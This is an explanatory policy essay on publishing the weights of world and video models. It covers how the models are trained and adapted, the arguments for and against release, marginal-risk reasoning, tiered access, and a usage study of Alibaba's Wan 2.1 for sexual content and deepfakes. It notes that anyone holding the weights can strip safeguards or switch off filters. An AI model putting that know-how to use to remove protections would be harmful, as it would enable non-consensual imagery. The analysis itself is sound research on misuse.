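# Publishing the weights of large world models: the case for and against

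## What is published when a world model is released

A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene or a physical system will develop, often in response to an action. Robotics companies use such models to try out movements in simulation, studios use closely related networks to make footage, and forecasters use models of the atmosphere. Training sets the model's weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. Alibaba (with its video model Wan), NVIDIA (with Cosmos) and Runway (with Praxis-1, a model for robots) let anyone download the weights. Google DeepMind keeps the weights of Genie 3, which generates scenes that a user can walk through, on its own servers. People disagree about whether publishing weights is wise, and much of the disagreement is about what these models compute and how easily a stranger can repurpose them, which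 are technical questions.

### Predicting the next observation

In *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) define a world model by its function: given a history of interaction and, optionally, a candidate sequence of actions, it predicts how the relevant parts of the environment may evolve. For a single step one can write this as

p(next observation | history, action)

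where p stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given".

For example, a robot arm stands beside a cup, with a camera above the table. The history is the last few camera frames and the arm's movements so far. The action is a command, such as "move the gripper five centimetres to the right". A good model might assign 80% probability to frames in which the cup slides, 15% to frames in which it tips over and 5% to frames in which the gripper slips past it (the figures are invented). If the command were "raise the gripper" instead, nearly all the probability should go to frames in which the cup stays put. Visual models rarely output such percentages. They draw one sample, a short video of one possible outcome, and a second run may produce a different one.

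To predict further ahead, the software adds the predicted frame to the history, takes the next command and repeats the process. A planner can test ten candidate commands this way and carry out the one predicted to leave the cup in the right place. Errors carry over, because if one prediction puts the cup a centimetre off, the next prediction starts from that position.

Some researchers require more than convincing video before they call a network a "world model". *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), another survey, reserves the term for models that capture how a robotic system evolves under actions. The survey by Wang and colleagues treats a video generator as a candidate, since plausible pictures do not yet prove that it captures the effects of actions. For questions about release, the looser usage is more practical because the file a company publishes is often a video generator, which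 other people then use to build models that follow actions.

### Five kinds and their users

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | Typical users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video generation model | Text, an image or earlier frames | A finished clip | Film-makers, advertisers, builders of other models |
| Interactive environment | A starting scene, then controls while the video runs | Video that keeps responding | Game designers, players, trainers of software agents |
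| World action model | Camera images and an instruction | Future video and the robot movements that go with it | Robotics teams |
| Model predicting in an internal representation | Video, sometimes with actions | Numerical features of the future, no pictures | Robot planners, vision researchers |
| Weather model | The recent state of the atmosphere | Its later state: temperature, wind and pressure on a grid | Forecasters |

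The first two rows differ in when the model receives instructions. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes a video generator, which takes its instructions once, at the start, from an interactive environment, which accepts a stream of them, such as key presses, each of which can change what follows.

A world action model also decides what the robot should do. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* describes it as a robot policy that starts from a pretrained world model or video model and learns to output actions. In the simplest design described in the tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a video model generates a picture of the future and a second network works out which movements would lead there. Other designs feed the video model's internal features to the controller, generate video and actions jointly, or use video prediction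 only as an extra training task.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 belongs in the fourth row. According to Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, it learns by predicting features of hidden parts of a video, and a variant, V-JEPA 2-AC, adds actions so that a planner can use it. Its predictions don't need to be converted back into pictures. Weather models also omit pictures, and they usually omit actions because nobody controls the atmosphere, which reduces the formula to a forecast from history alone.

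The rows of the table describe uses more than files, and a single model can cover more than one row. NVIDIA lists six combinations of input and output for its 2026 model, Cosmos 3, and they cover the first and third rows as well as prediction from a given action.

### How a video model learns, and how others redirect it

*Wan* (2025), Alibaba's technical report on its Wan 2.1 models, sets out the usual training recipe. A separate network first compresses the footage. A clip of 81 frames at 1280 by 720 pixels, about five seconds, holds some 224 million colour values; the compressor shrinks height and width eightfold and time about fourfold, which leaves roughly 4.8 million numbers. Call this compressed clip x₁, and call a block of random noise of the same size x₀. The training program picks a mixing level t between 0 and 1 and blends the two:

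x_t = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

The main network receives the blend, the level t and a caption c, and must output the direction that leads from the noise to the clip, v = x₁ − x₀. The penalty for a wrong answer is the squared error,

‖u(x_t, c, t; θ) − v‖²

where u is the network's output and θ stands for its weights. The program adjusts θ to reduce the penalty and repeats this over a collection of billions of images and videos. To make a new video, the software starts from pure noise, moves a small step in the direction the network gives, and continues until a clean clip remains. The compressor's other half turns that into pixels.

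A network can hardly recover a clip of a falling cup from near-total noise unless its weights hold something about how cups fall. The same is true of faces, cloth and walking people. The network learns these regularities even though no term in the penalty covers physics, and all downstream users want them.

In *Most of the Way There*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how little it takes to adapt a video model to a robot. They started from MiniMax H3, an open-weight video model with 33 billion parameters (individual weights), and froze all of them. They turned each robot command into thirty numbers giving the position, orientation and grip of both arms. Small new layers convert those numbers into adjustments inside the frozen network. These layers start at zero, so the video model's behavior is unchanged before training. The layers and a second set of small additions have 114 million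 parameters in total, or 0.34% of the model, and the team trained them on about 65 hours of robot video. They called the result Dianjing.

The team tested its changes step by step, scoring how closely the generated video agreed with recordings of real robots. Unmodified H3 scored 24.5. Training on robot footage without the commands raised the score to 38.7, and adding the commands raised it to 52.7. Concentrating the training on very noisy blends, the stage at which a video model settles layout and motion, raised it to 61.2, and a method for carrying earlier footage into the next stretch of video raised it to 63.3. These numbers come from only 47 episodes and rest partly on the team's own evaluator. On the benchmark's official test, though, Dianjing came first on four of five tracks. On one of them it scored 73.48, against 73.20 for GE-Sim 2.0, a dedicated robot simulator whose developers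 had used more than 1,000 hours of data. Long sequences remain hard, and Dianjing's score on them fell to 56.43 with the same type of robot.

Developers have also built interactive models from Wan. *ABot-World-0* (2026) describes retraining all the weights of Wan 2.2 on video paired with control inputs to produce an environment that a user steers from the keyboard. For the same stage of training, *Advancing Open-source World Models* (2026) reports freezing the main network and training only the added action layers, which takes less compute. *Astra* (2025) describes another interactive model that began as Wan 2.1.

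A film-maker needs less than this. The *Wan* report lists animating a still image, editing a video by instruction and producing personalised video among the model's applications. The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model* reports that H3's weights allow further training on custom footage, characters or a particular visual style. In practice a "character" is a folder of images or clips, and the procedure is the same whether the folder shows an invented hero, an actor under contract or a classmate who knows nothing about it. In the last case the result is a deepfake, realistic synthetic footage of a real person doing something they never did. Film-making, robot training and deepfakes all use the same stored knowledge of how bodies and objects move, and differ only in the small amount of data and code that someone adds at the end.

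### Weights, code, data and adapters

The weights are a file. At two bytes per parameter, Wan's larger model, which has 14 billion parameters, takes up about 28 gigabytes and H3 about 66, so either fits on a memory stick.

An open-weight release publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, count a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer withholds the data and code and attaches conditions of use. A fully open release also includes the training data and code. The term "open model" is used loosely, and *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online community that runs models at home, applies it to both kinds of release. The distinction matters most to researchers, who can probe how a model behaves with the weights alone but need the training data to trace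 a bias to its origin.

Developers tend to publish some parts of a world model and withhold others. With Cosmos 3, NVIDIA published weights, training scripts, deployment tools and synthetic datasets for adapting the model. The Decoder reports that MiniMax withheld H3's module for 2K resolution and the one that prepares prompts and reference material. H3's licence also limits commercial use to companies with less than $20 million in revenue.

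Fine-tuning means training a published model further on new data, at a small fraction of the original cost. It can change every weight, or it can leave them all alone and add an adapter. The common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Suppose one layer of the model is a table W of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, 25 million numbers in all. The trainer freezes W and learns two thin tables instead, B (5,000 by 32) and A (32 by 5,000), and the adapted model uses

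W + BA

in place of W. The thin tables hold 320,000 numbers, about 1.3% of the original. People can trade such a file separately from the model, and anyone who has the model can attach it or take it off again. All the parameters that the Dianjing team trained, LoRA and action layers together, would come to roughly 230 megabytes at two bytes each.

### The hardware

Publishing a model's weights gives people a file, but they still need a machine to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) considers the two separately because a developer may release a model that few people can afford to run. It puts the price of one H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), at about $25,000 in early 2025, and notes that renting is often easier.

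World models vary widely in the hardware they need. The smallest Wan model, with 1.3 billion parameters, needs 8.19 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming cards have, and *ABot-World-0* runs on a single desktop GPU. NVIDIA designed the 16-billion-parameter version of Cosmos 3 for a workstation card and the 64-billion version for data centres. *MiniMax H3*, a guide to running H3 with the model-serving program vLLM, gives a four-GPU configuration and reports that an accelerated variant produces 15 seconds of video with sound in 10.8 seconds on eight NVIDIA B300 processors.

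Adapting a model takes more hardware than running it, but far less than training a new one. AIBuildAI made its *Robot World Model (Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B fine-tune)* by retraining every weight of a two-billion-parameter Cosmos model on robot data, in a single 29-hour run on eight A100 GPUs. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes fine-tuning DreamZero, a world action model, on one rented machine with eight B200s. The Dianjing team used 32 H20s. A university group or a start-up could afford this much computing, but a hobbyist with one GPU is limited to fine-tuning small models and training adapters.

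### What changes on publication

Kapoor and colleagues trace both the benefits and the risks of openness to five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. They wrote in early 2024 with language and image models in mind, but none of the five properties depends on what a model produces.

Releasing the weights gives more people access to the model. A developer can ask for a name or an age before the download, but such conditions are hard to enforce. Meta restricted its first LLaMA language model to approved researchers in 2023, and the weights were soon circulating anyway. Some people still lack the skill or hardware to use released weights. Release also allows deeper customisation, because holders of the weights can fine-tune them, compress them or cut parts away, and can remove any behaviour the developer trained in for safety. Some companies sell fine-tuning of closed models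 too, within limits they set. Holders can also run the model locally, so a hospital or a factory can adapt it to its own footage without sending any of it to the developer.

Fourth, the developer cannot take the model back. It can remove the download page and ask hosting sites to do the same, which stops new copies from those sources. Existing copies keep working, and their owners can pass them on.

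Last, the developer no longer observes what people do with the model. Someone can run it on a private computer without anyone else knowing. A commercial platform that hosts models knows which ones its customers use, and Kapoor and colleagues see some room there for developers and hosts to moderate together. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can log requests, refuse them or close an account. It can also add an external guardrail, a filter that checks the prompt before it reaches the model or the video before it reaches the user. Developers can also ship such a filter with published weights, as NVIDIA did with Cosmos. But the filter is a separate program, and Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that someone who holds the weights can therefore switch it off.

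## The arguments for and against release

Most of the arguments about publishing weights predate today's world models. Researchers, companies and officials developed them for language and image models in 2023 and 2024, and developers of robot and video models now use them with little change. The arguments are short when written out as premises, and writing them out this way shows that the two sides disagree on fewer points than their slogans suggest.

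### The case for release

1. Some valuable work requires the weights themselves, because a company's servers return only finished outputs.
2. Most people who could do this work cannot afford to train a comparable model.
3. The value of the work exceeds the harm that publication adds.
4. So the developer should publish.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, makes premise 1 plausible. To find out whether a video model keeps track of a cup that has passed behind a box, a researcher has to examine the network's internal numbers, which the finished clip does not contain. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list this work among the benefits of openness, along with replication, since outsiders can check a developer's claims on the same model. They concede that weights alone do not let anyone repeat the training.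 Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its own language models.

Outsiders can also look for dangers in an open model. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, can modify the model with the same public tools a real attacker would use. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report for President Biden by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, describes access to weights as necessary for most useful testing but insufficient for the most thorough kind.

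Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) applies premise 1 to robots. The company writes that open weights let hardware developers run, inspect and adapt the model on their own terms. Each robot design needs its own fine-tuning, often on a customer's private footage. Praxis-1 can also run on a computer inside the robot, which helps where the network connection is poor. But Runway's account also shows a limit of the premise, since three partner companies had the model running on a legged humanoid, an industrial arm and a two-armed warehouse robot before the public could download it. A developer can therefore secure part of the benefit by sharing weights under contract. Publication extends access to everyone without a contract, including university groups and small firms that the developer would never have agreed to meet.

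NTIA compares AI models to television shows and books, where the first copy is very expensive and every further copy is cheap. A start-up that builds on published weights avoids paying to train a model or to use a hosted one. But CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted before the NTIA report appeared that if customers choose the free model, developers earn less and have less reason to pay for the next one.

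Many supporters care most about who controls the technology. CSET quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who thought proprietary systems posed much greater near-term dangers than the misuse of open ones. It also quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who accused lobbyists for large companies of promoting licence requirements that would hold back open competitors. NTIA was less sure that open weights do much for competition. A handful of firms may still own the computing power and employ the specialists, and a firm can publish a model to get others to build on its technology and to weaken its rivals. Praxis-1 runs on NVIDIA processors both in the data centre and on the robot, so NVIDIA, which promotes open world models together with Runway, gains customers as more people use the model. A company's decision to publish is therefore weak evidence for premise 3, although these commercial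 motives don't refute the case for release.

Runway also makes a national argument, tying American leadership in "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines, partly to more open and interoperable American models. NTIA argued similarly in a 2024 report that foreign developers who can use an American model have less reason to build their own or adopt a rival's. It also warned that rival states could save money by building on American weights, which would undercut US restrictions on chip exports. Any government can make the national argument for its own companies. Alibaba's Wan, for example, is as easy to download in California as Praxis-1 is in Shenzhen.

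### The case against

1. A developer that publishes weights permanently gives up its main means of stopping misuse.
2. Some people who download them will use them for abuse, crime or war.
3. The victims bear the harm, and the developer mostly does not.
4. So a developer that consults only its own interests will publish some models that do more harm than good.

Premise 1, that release is permanent, is the least disputed. Mistral AI, a French developer, published one of its language models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server to shut down. Permanence also affects honest users. Tse and colleagues point out that a company hosting its own model can fix a flaw for all customers at once, whereas a correction to published weights helps only those who install it. If a robot model misjudges how glass slides on steel, some warehouses will keep using the flawed version for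 years.

Removing safeguards takes some skill, and one might hope that this keeps most people out. Tse and colleagues explain why it may not. They distinguish ordinary users, who change nothing, from skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like those of the original developer. A single team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result, and ordinary users then download the stripped version. Thousands of such versions of language models are already on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

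A hosted service can also attach a watermark or a record of origin to every video it produces. Someone who runs the published model on their own hardware can omit these, so platforms and fact-checkers have one fewer clue to where a video came from.

How much a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights depends on how well it would have used its control. NTIA cites OpenAI, which found and disrupted state-linked hackers because they were using its hosted ChatGPT. NTIA also observes that such people use closed models even when open ones are available. Hosting does not guarantee that a developer will prevent misuse. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that in late December 2025 users of Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, made sexualised images of real people on a large scale. But a developer that hosts its model can still intervene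 late, which is not possible once it has published the weights.

Premise 3 describes what economists call an externality, here a harm to someone outside the transaction. A person whose classmate makes a sexual deepfake of her never downloaded the model or agreed to its licence. Kamachee and colleagues list psychological, financial and reputational harm, most of it to women and girls. They also note that developers have commercial reasons to release quickly, which liability and disclosure rules could offset. People are harmed through hosted models too, but they can at least identify a company to complain to.

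Armies can download open weights as easily as anyone else. NTIA lists combat simulation, target recognition and drone swarms among the uses that rival states might explore with open models. A licence can forbid military use, but this has little effect. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recounts that Chinese researchers allegedly built a military tool on Meta's Llama although its licence prohibited such use. A model that predicts how a tracked vehicle will cross rubble is useful to both a rescue service and an army, and no filter could tell from the video which of them is using it. Still, NTIA could not establish how much open weights add to military research, and CSET raised the possibility that armed forces would find open models too unreliable and prefer to work with a developer directly.

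Few opponents want every model closed. The Centre for the Governance of AI, in a passage that CSET quotes, restricts its argument to "some highly capable foundation models". Kamachee and colleagues say that their evidence on deepfakes does not show that open-weight models are harmful on balance. So the dispute is mostly about particular models, and for each one it depends on how much harm publication adds, which is the subject of premise 3 of the case for release.

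### Marginal risk

The usual name for that quantity is marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

"Expected" means a rare harm counts in proportion to its probability. An example with invented numbers shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose people in some country would make 1,000 abusive deepfake videos in a year with existing tools. If a new video model is released, they make 1,150 instead, 600 with the new model and 550 with the old tools.

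A newspaper might report 600 abusive videos made with the new model. The marginal figure is 150, because the other 450 would have been made with another tool anyway. A developer who says "they would have used another tool" is right about only those 450.

Counting videos also leaves out how harmful each one is. Suppose a video made with the old tools causes 1 unit of harm and one made with the new model causes 1.2, because it is more convincing. Harm with the release is then 550 × 1 + 600 × 1.2 = 1,270 units, against 1,000 without it. The marginal harm is 270 units, and 90 of them come from people who switched to a better tool.

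NTIA built its 2024 report on the idea of marginal risk. Biden's executive order of October 2023 had asked for an assessment of open weights, and the agency drew on 332 public comments. The report counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, from other technologies such as search engines, and from open models already in circulation. This was meant to avoid stricter rules for open models than for equally risky alternatives. NTIA added that having one unsafe model in circulation does not make it wise to distribute another.

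NTIA judged that open models had increased the marginal risk of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). It found the size of the increase unclear for most other dangers. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at the time but did not rule out restrictions later, and it advised the government to monitor the field and prepare to act. President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025, but the method of comparison is still in use.

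Builders of world models now use the same reasoning, usually in a sentence or two. *OnlyAct* (2026), which presents a video world model for robots, answers a checklist question about safeguards with "not applicable", on the grounds that the misuse risk is comparable to that of AdaWorld, the model it builds on. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) gives the same answer for a different reason. Its model covers only a single robot arm at a table and cannot generate people, and the team would reconsider restricted access if it moved to general video. The *RoboAlign-R1* answer is stronger because a reader can check it against the model alone, while the *OnlyAct* answer depends on whether the earlier decision to publish AdaWorld was sound.

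### Ten small steps

If every developer compares its new model only with the previous release, small increases in harm can add up to a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harm stands at 100 units a year, each new model raises it by 5%, and a rule permits any release that adds no more than 5%. The next ten releases all pass, and after the tenth, harm stands at 100 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 163 units. The same rule would have blocked a single model that raised harm by 63%.

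*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a developer must not justify an open release by comparing it with its own previous release, because each release raises the baseline for the next and nobody can withdraw the earlier ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of research for some thirty governments, compares this gradual increase in risk to water heating up around a frog that fails to notice.

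A fixed baseline avoids the drift. If the rule were "no more than 25% above the starting level", the fourth release would pass at about 122 units and the fifth would fail at about 128. But the developer of the fifth model could fairly object that it adds no more than the others did, and that blocking it leaves the first four in circulation.

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The marginal figure is the effect of one decision, which a single developer controls. Measuring from a fixed baseline gives the total effect on society, which only someone who can bind many developers controls. A developer should also count the later releases for which its own will serve as a precedent. The total need not keep rising. The 2025 safety report notes that better defences can keep marginal risk low while models improve. In the example, detection software that cut harm by 5%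 after each release would roughly cancel the increase.

### When a comparable model is already public

A developer may accept all this and still consider restraint pointless:

1. A model about as capable is already public.
2. Anyone who wants to misuse such a model will use that one.
3. So withholding or weakening the new model prevents no harm and sacrifices its benefits.

Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it for sexual deepfakes. They argue from harm reduction, the idea that a measure can be worthwhile even if determined people get round it. Many perpetrators are teenagers with little technical skill, and extra effort puts some of them off. They compare this to online piracy. Pirated films remain available to anyone who searches hard enough, yet one study they cite found that removing the links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to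 14%. In the worked example, the 150 additional videos come from people who will make a deepfake with an easy tool but not with an awkward one.

They also argue that the first widely available version of a tool shapes what users expect and what other developers build. LAION-5B, a public collection of web images, appeared in March 2022. Researchers found CSAM in it in December 2023, and its makers issued a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had trained popular image generators on the original, and people still use them. A video model can similarly become a standard as volunteers write guides and adapters for it, so an unsafe early choice continues to have effects after a safer model exists.

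The piracy comparison has limits. A film fan needs a working link for every new film, but someone who wants a video model only has to find it once. The studies also measured changes to search results, which are more up to search engines and hosting sites than to the original developer. Kamachee and colleagues mostly ask developers to publish more safely, by filtering training data, testing models after fine-tuning and releasing them gradually. They regard powerful open-weight models as probably inevitable. Their reply therefore supports safeguards well, but supports keeping weights closed only indirectly.

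The argument that a comparable model is already available is strongest when the users are skilled and the new model adds nothing. A military laboratory, for example, needs only one good copy and can cope with a difficult installation. The argument is doubtful for casual misuse, because casual users may not be able to get the existing model running. The existing model is also often not comparable in practice, because "comparable" tends to mean comparable on a benchmark. A new model that scores no higher but runs on a gaming card instead of a server can be used by many more people.

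The argument also weakens a developer's case for the benefits of release. If an equivalent model is already public, robot builders and film-makers can use that one. NTIA applied its three comparisons to benefits as well as risks, and by that method a redundant release adds almost no harm but also almost no benefit. A developer can answer this objection by showing that its model is better for robots and no better for deepfakes. That may be true of a narrow robot model, but it is much harder to show for a general video generator.

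### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues, who work at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, want to replace the choice between open and closed with a scale. The riskier the model, the more a developer would have to demonstrate before widening access. *Beyond the Binary* does not number the tiers, but it describes four levels:

| Level | Who holds the weights | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
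| Open release | Anyone | Most models |
| Verified access | Approved researchers, under security conditions | Models above a risk threshold that offer clear scientific benefits |
| Sandbox | The developer; others experiment on its copy | Research that can do without the weights |
| No release | The developer | Models that nobody can show to be safe enough |

Verified access has a precedent in UK Biobank, which holds health records and genetic data and checks researchers before giving them access. National AI safety institutes would work out the thresholds with specialists in fields such as biosecurity.

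Tse and colleagues propose something similar with green, yellow and red zones, and they set lower thresholds for open models than for hosted ones because hosted models have further protections. Their one practical example is the language model GLM-5.3. Z.AI first let selected security partners evaluate it, then widened access, and published the weights last. The example comes from a framework that Z.AI helped write, and it is better evidence that a company can follow this sequence than that the sequence works.

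One objection is that a partly restricted model is not open at all. *Beyond the Binary* cites an essay for the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source. The essay's title states that openness is binary. The objection is partly about the meaning of "open", but it is also practical, because a verified-access scheme needs someone to decide who counts as a researcher, and people who support openness because they distrust gatekeepers will not welcome a new gatekeeper.

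Leaks are a more serious problem. Meta's first LLaMA was, in effect, a verified-access release, and its weights leaked. Özcan and colleagues would require recipients to meet security standards, but if a thousand recipients hold the weights, a theft from any one of them could turn verified access into open release. Only the sandbox avoids this, but it prevents robotics teams from running the model locally, which they want to do.

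*Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that developers would also have to pay for the staff, monitoring and infrastructure that the tiers require, and Kamachee and colleagues warn that staged release burdens small developers and academics more than large companies. A rule meant to make openness safe could therefore limit publication to the firms that can afford to follow it. One developer's caution also does not stop another from publishing. Özcan and colleagues themselves describe companies publishing models much like those that others hold back as too dangerous. They propose shared standards as the remedy, but these do not exist yet.

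The biggest difficulty for world models may be where the thresholds are set. Both proposals concentrate on the most capable general-purpose models and on catastrophic misuse, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter measures for models well below the frontier. Yet Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model used to make CSAM, had only 860 million parameters, and NTIA's official remit began at 10 billion. A scheme that sorts models by general capability could therefore allow the kind of release behind the best-documented harm. It would need a separate test for realistic images of people. *RoboAlign-R1* draws roughly this line for itself.

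### The facts that would settle it

People who weigh freedom and safety differently will go on disagreeing whatever the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) allows that for models not capable enough to be dangerous the benefits may outweigh the added risk, and says that even this depends on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. But a good deal of the dispute is about facts that someone could in principle find out:

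- How many people who misuse a new model would otherwise have used an older tool? This is the 450 out of 600 in the invented example, and the marginal risk cannot be calculated without it. Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with what is already available.
- Do safeguards survive fine-tuning? Kamachee and colleagues looked at the published reports on ten popular open video models and found none that mentioned testing for sexual content after harmful fine-tuning.
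- How much of the benefit requires public weights? Runway's partners managed with private access. Nobody has counted the projects that would not have happened without a public download.
- Does one developer's caution influence others? The argument from adoption assumes that it does. If competitors simply take the users, caution achieves much less.
- How long does withholding a model delay its equivalent? For language models, a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, which *Beyond the Binary* cites, put open models 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. A delay of that length is worth having if platforms use it to build detection tools and legislators use it to protect victims, and worth very little if they do not.

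## Wan 2.1: an open video model and sexual deepfakes

Few open video models have as much evidence of both use and misuse as Wan 2.1, so it is a good place to look for the facts needed to judge marginal risk. In late February 2025, Alibaba (2025) announced that it had made four models freely available. Two turn text into video, one with 14 billion parameters and one with 1.3 billion. The other two, both with 14 billion, can also start from a still picture and differ in the resolution of the video they produce.

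Anyone could download the weights from Hugging Face or from Alibaba's own site, ModelScope. Alibaba offered them to academics, researchers and commercial institutions worldwide. Kamachee and colleagues compared the terms of ten open video models and found that Wan 2.1's licence does not mention non-consensual imagery.

Wan 2.1 took first place on VBench, a set of tests for generated video, with a score of 86.22%, and Alibaba pointed out that it was the only open model in the top five. VBench scores videos on qualities such as lively movement, correct colours and the right placement of objects. A high score doesn't show how easily people can misuse a model, though convincing movement attracts every kind of user. The small model could produce five seconds of video at 480p, roughly the sharpness of a DVD, in about four minutes on a standard laptop.

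Alibaba expected people to modify the models. It recommended the small one for academic research and further development, and it cited more than 100,000 derivatives of its Qwen language models as a sign of success. Researchers have since built the interactive environments Astra and ABot-World-0 from Wan models.

Pornography hobbyists adopted Wan at least as quickly, within about 24 hours, and shared dozens of short videos, according to 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine*. The news site also found excitement about the model in a separate group whose members exchange sexual videos of real people without their consent. One member said somebody had already made a sexual adapter for it. The article therefore documents pornography on the first day and keen interest from people who make deepfakes, which is a little less than its headline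 might suggest.

The same member compared Wan with HunyuanVideo, an open model that the Chinese company Tencent had released the previous December and that was already popular in the group. This comparison is limited but useful evidence about marginal risk. Some of the videos the group made with Wan probably replaced ones they would have made with HunyuanVideo. But they welcomed Wan because it handled complicated movement better, which makes each video more convincing and presumably more harmful to the person in it.

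### How the usage study worked

To try to learn how people used Wan after the first day, Kamachee and colleagues counted search results. They first searched Hugging Face for every general-purpose video model from 2024 or later that, as of 8 October 2025, had more than 10,000 downloads in the preceding month. They then grouped related files into ten families, counting Wan 2.1, Wan 2.2 and other people's repackaged copies together as "Wan 2.x".

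Finding somewhere to count them was harder, because most of the more than 50 websites, applications and chat groups the team looked at offered no way to count results. The team settled on six Reddit forums, three for AI art in general and three for sexual material; Civitai, a site where people share models, adapters and videos; and an archive that keeps copies of Civitai's content out of reach of the site's moderators.

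In November 2025 the team searched the Reddit forums for each family's name and counted the results. On Civitai and the archive it searched for models twice, once with the filter for sexual content on and once with it off, and treated the difference as sexual content, which the study labels NSFW ("not safe for work"). The table gives each family's percentage of the results.

| Family | Reddit, NSFW | Reddit, other | Ratio | Civitai and archive, NSFW | Civitai and archive, other | Ratio |
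|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40.08 | 15.79 | 2.54 | 61.96 | 41.20 | 1.50 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 45.51 | 23.95 | 1.90 | 7.81 | 8.80 | 0.89 |
| HunyuanVideo | 6.04 | 8.66 | 0.70 | 15.85 | 23.67 | 0.67 |
| LTX-Video | 0.45 | 10.88 | 0.04 | 5.85 | 2.51 | 2.33 |
| The remaining families together | 7.93 | 40.73 | 0.19 | 8.53 | 23.82 | 0.36 |

The ratio is

share of NSFW results ÷ share of other results

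and a value above 1 means that a family is more prominent in sexual content than elsewhere. For Wan on Reddit that is 40.08 ÷ 15.79, or 2.54. It does not follow that most people who use Wan make sexual videos. Suppose the general forums returned 10,000 results in all and the sexual ones 1,000 (invented totals). Wan would then have 1,579 ordinary results and about 401 sexual ones, and its ratio would still be 2.54.

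The team also counted finished videos on Civitai. Among those made with these model families, Wan accounted for 94.08% of the NSFW videos and 90.62% of the others, a ratio of only 1.04, so it dominated whatever the videos showed. These shares are also the best available measure of Wan's popularity with ordinary hobbyists.

### What the shares can and cannot prove

Kamachee and colleagues name four model families that people use disproportionately for sexual content: Wan, Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video. The evidence is much stronger for Wan than for the other three, because only Wan is above 1 on all three measures. Stable Video Diffusion, from the British company Stability AI, had a larger share of the NSFW results on Reddit than Wan but was below 1 on Civitai and the archive. LTX-Video scored 2.33 there and almost nothing on Reddit. HunyuanVideo was above 1 only in the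 count of finished videos.

A family's ratio also depends on which others are in the comparison, since the shares in each column have to add up to 100. Wan's large share of the NSFW column lowers the other families' ratios. HunyuanVideo has a ratio of 0.67 on Civitai and the archive, but without Wan it would have 41.7% of the remaining NSFW results and 40.3% of the remaining other results, a ratio of about 1.04.

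A search result on Reddit is any post that matches the model's name, so it can just as easily be a request for installation help or a complaint about the results as a video. The study covers only English-language sites, which is a real gap because several of the models come from China. It also could not count many of the private groups where people exchange deepfakes, because they offer no usable search totals.

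The largest gap is between NSFW content and NCII. Most of the sexual content in such a count might show invented characters or consenting adults, and the study cannot separate these from a video of somebody's classmate. The researchers assume that a model's use for sexual content in general is an informative proxy for its use in abuse. A decent argument for this is that a model needs the same or very similar abilities for both.

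That argument supports using the proxy to judge which models can produce sexual deepfakes, but gives much less support for using it to estimate how many deepfakes people make with them. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, six months before the count, so some of the most relevant adapters were presumably gone from the site by then, although the archive may hold copies.

Some later data in the study has the same weakness. In May 2026 the team searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words that often accompany abusive material and found more than 29,000 models. The team cautions that a single word in a model's name does not establish its purpose, and the total includes image generators as well as video models. The count suggests that many questionable models are available, but it is not evidence about Wan in particular.

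### Did Alibaba's safeguards matter?

The study's subtitle, *How Company Choices Predictably Shape Misuse Patterns*, is a causal claim. To support it, Kamachee and colleagues searched each family's documents for evidence of five precautions: filtering sexual material out of the training data, suppressing the ability after training, testing for it, releasing the model in stages, and prohibiting NCII in the licence.

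The team found one sentence about filtering in the technical report for Wan. In it, Alibaba said it had scored all its training data for sexual content and filtered out what was inappropriate, but not how strict the filter was. The team asked Alibaba for details and received no reply. Given how popular Wan became for sexual content, they conclude that the filter does not appear to have been a strong safeguard.

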